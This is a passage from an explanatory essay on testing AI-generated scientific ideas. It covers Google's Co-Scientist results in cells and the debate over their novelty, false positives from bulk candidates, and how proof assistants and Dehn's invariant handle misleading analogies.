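Researchers have tested suggestions from Google's Co-Scientist, a system of cooperating language-model agents, on living cells. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, covers three biomedical cases. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)*, existing drugs that the system proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia selectively killed cancer cells at doses doctors could use. Some of the targets it proposed for liver fibrosis (scarring) led to reduced scarring in organoids, small clumps of human tissue grown in a laboratory.

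These experiments show an effect in cells, which is much stronger evidence than a high rating, but they don't show that the drugs would help a patient. Nature Asia, summarising this paper and one on a similar system called Robin, notes that the treatments Robin proposed still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. The same is true of the treatments Co-Scientist proposed. *Scientific slop*, a 2026 review of generative AI in genomics, calls Co-Scientist's liver and bacterial examples preliminary.

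The third case is the most disputed. Certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria inside particles that resemble viruses. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had found how the same pieces reach different species. The pieces build their own shells but take tails from various viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. Before publishing this, the group put the question to Co-Scientist, and it ranked the same explanation first. Penadés and Costa also co-authored the Co-Scientist paper.

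The system couldn't have copied the answer, which was unpublished. But *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist had received the group's 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The system still had to infer that the tails could come from viruses of other species. Penadés told the magazine that all the parts of the answer had already been published and that the system had put them together. A specialist who commented on the liver study was less impressed, saying that the proposed drugs were already known to counter scarring.

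The dispute is more about novelty than validity, since the Imperial group's own experiments had confirmed the bacterial mechanism. Swanson also drew an unpublished conclusion from published findings in his work on fish oil, so an inference of this kind can still have value. But because its parts had already been published, the inference was a shorter step than the phrase "unpublished discovery" suggests. The researchers also supplied the question, and choosing a question with an interesting answer is a large part of the work.

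### What a successful test leaves open

A test can establish that one version of an idea produced a certain result under certain conditions, but not that the analogy behind the idea was sound, since a method may work for reasons unrelated to the comparison that suggested it. Similarly, when a coding agent gets poor results from a borrowed method, the cause may be the analogy, the code or the choice of data. King lists telling a failed theory from a failed experiment among the abilities that automated scientists still need to acquire.

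A positive result can be a false positive if researchers test many weak candidates. In the earlier example, a novelty filter left 20 real connections and 540 spurious ones. Suppose an experiment detects 80 percent of the real connections and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the spurious ones. It would confirm 16 real connections and 27 spurious ones, so only 37 percent of the confirmed connections would be real. Repeating the experiment independently on those 43 would leave about 13 real connections and one or two spurious ones, raising the share that are real to roughly 90 percent. A single positive test is therefore much weaker evidence when a system has supplied the candidates in bulk, and readers need to know how many others the researchers tested.

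Published work often omits that number. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin both call for better access to negative results. Automated systems could help because they can record every idea they generate, test and abandon.

Researchers usually choose which ideas to test by reading about them, before they have any results. In a blind comparison by Li and Chen, a judge saw 26 pairs, each with an idea that researchers had carried out and a rewrite of it that nobody had tested. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to related papers didn't prevent this. Evidently, smoother writing can make an idea more appealing even when the rewrite leaves out what researchers learned from experiments.

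Cost further limits which ideas get tested. The 43 projects in the human trial took about 4,400 hours, and at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus each, the participants' pay came to about $114,000. Shen and colleagues' system, by contrast, generates an analogy and a solution for about two cents. Researchers therefore tend to choose quick tests, such as a new prompt, a 15-minute training run, a method with available code or an existing drug on cells in a dish. Success rates from these tests may not apply to ideas that need new equipment or years of fieldwork, as many proposals to connect distant fields do.

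### When a proof replaces the experiment

Mathematics avoids several of these problems because, as King points out, mathematicians establish claims by proof rather than experiment. An analogy may suggest a theorem or a way to prove it, but it can't serve as a step in the proof. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. If a misleading analogy leaves a gap in a proof, the program rejects the proof.

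The comparison of squares with cubes passes such a check, but another comparison between flat and solid shapes does not. Any polygon can be cut into finitely many pieces and rearranged into any other polygon of the same area. Max Dehn proved in 1900 that the same is not true of solids, because a cube cannot be cut up this way and reassembled as a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces, of the same volume. Many examples seem to support the analogy, since every prism can be cut up and reassembled as a cube of the same volume.

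Dehn's argument uses a quantity that cutting can't change. Choose a function $f$ that gives every angle a number, so that $f(a+b)=f(a)+f(b)$ and $f(180°)=0$. For a solid $P$ whose edges have lengths $\ell_e$ and whose faces meet there at angles $\theta_e$, define

$$D(P)=\sum_e \ell_e\,f(\theta_e)$$

If a cut divides an edge, the lengths of the parts add up to the original length. If it divides the angle at an edge, the values of $f$ add up in the same way. A cut also creates new edges, but the angles around each new edge add up to 180 or 360 degrees, so these edges add nothing to the total. The total for all the pieces therefore equals $D$ for the original solid, however the pieces are arranged.

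The faces of a cube meet at 90 degrees. Twice $f(90°)$ is $f(180°)$, which is zero, so $f(90°)$ is zero and so is $D$. The faces of a regular tetrahedron meet at about 70.5 degrees, which is not a rational multiple of 180 degrees. Mathematicians can therefore choose an $f$ that equals 1 at that angle, which makes $D$ six times the length of an edge. The two values of $D$ differ, so no set of pieces can form both solids. The proof also shows that the analogy fails because solids have angles along their edges that must match, and polygons have nothing comparable.

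A valid proof is equally certain whether a system finds it on the first attempt or after a million failures. The best result from a million noisy experiments, by contrast, probably owes much to luck. The failed proof attempts still use resources, and measuring how often distant analogies help mathematicians would require a record of them. A finished proof doesn't have to mention the analogy that inspired it.

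Two kinds of error can get past a proof assistant. The formal statement may not express what the researcher meant, so a person has to check it. And a theorem about two models doesn't show that either model describes the world. In Kulikowski's kriging example, mathematicians can prove that the two methods give the same estimates under the same assumptions. But geologists have to drill to find out whether the amount of ore in a particular hillside varies as those assumptions require.
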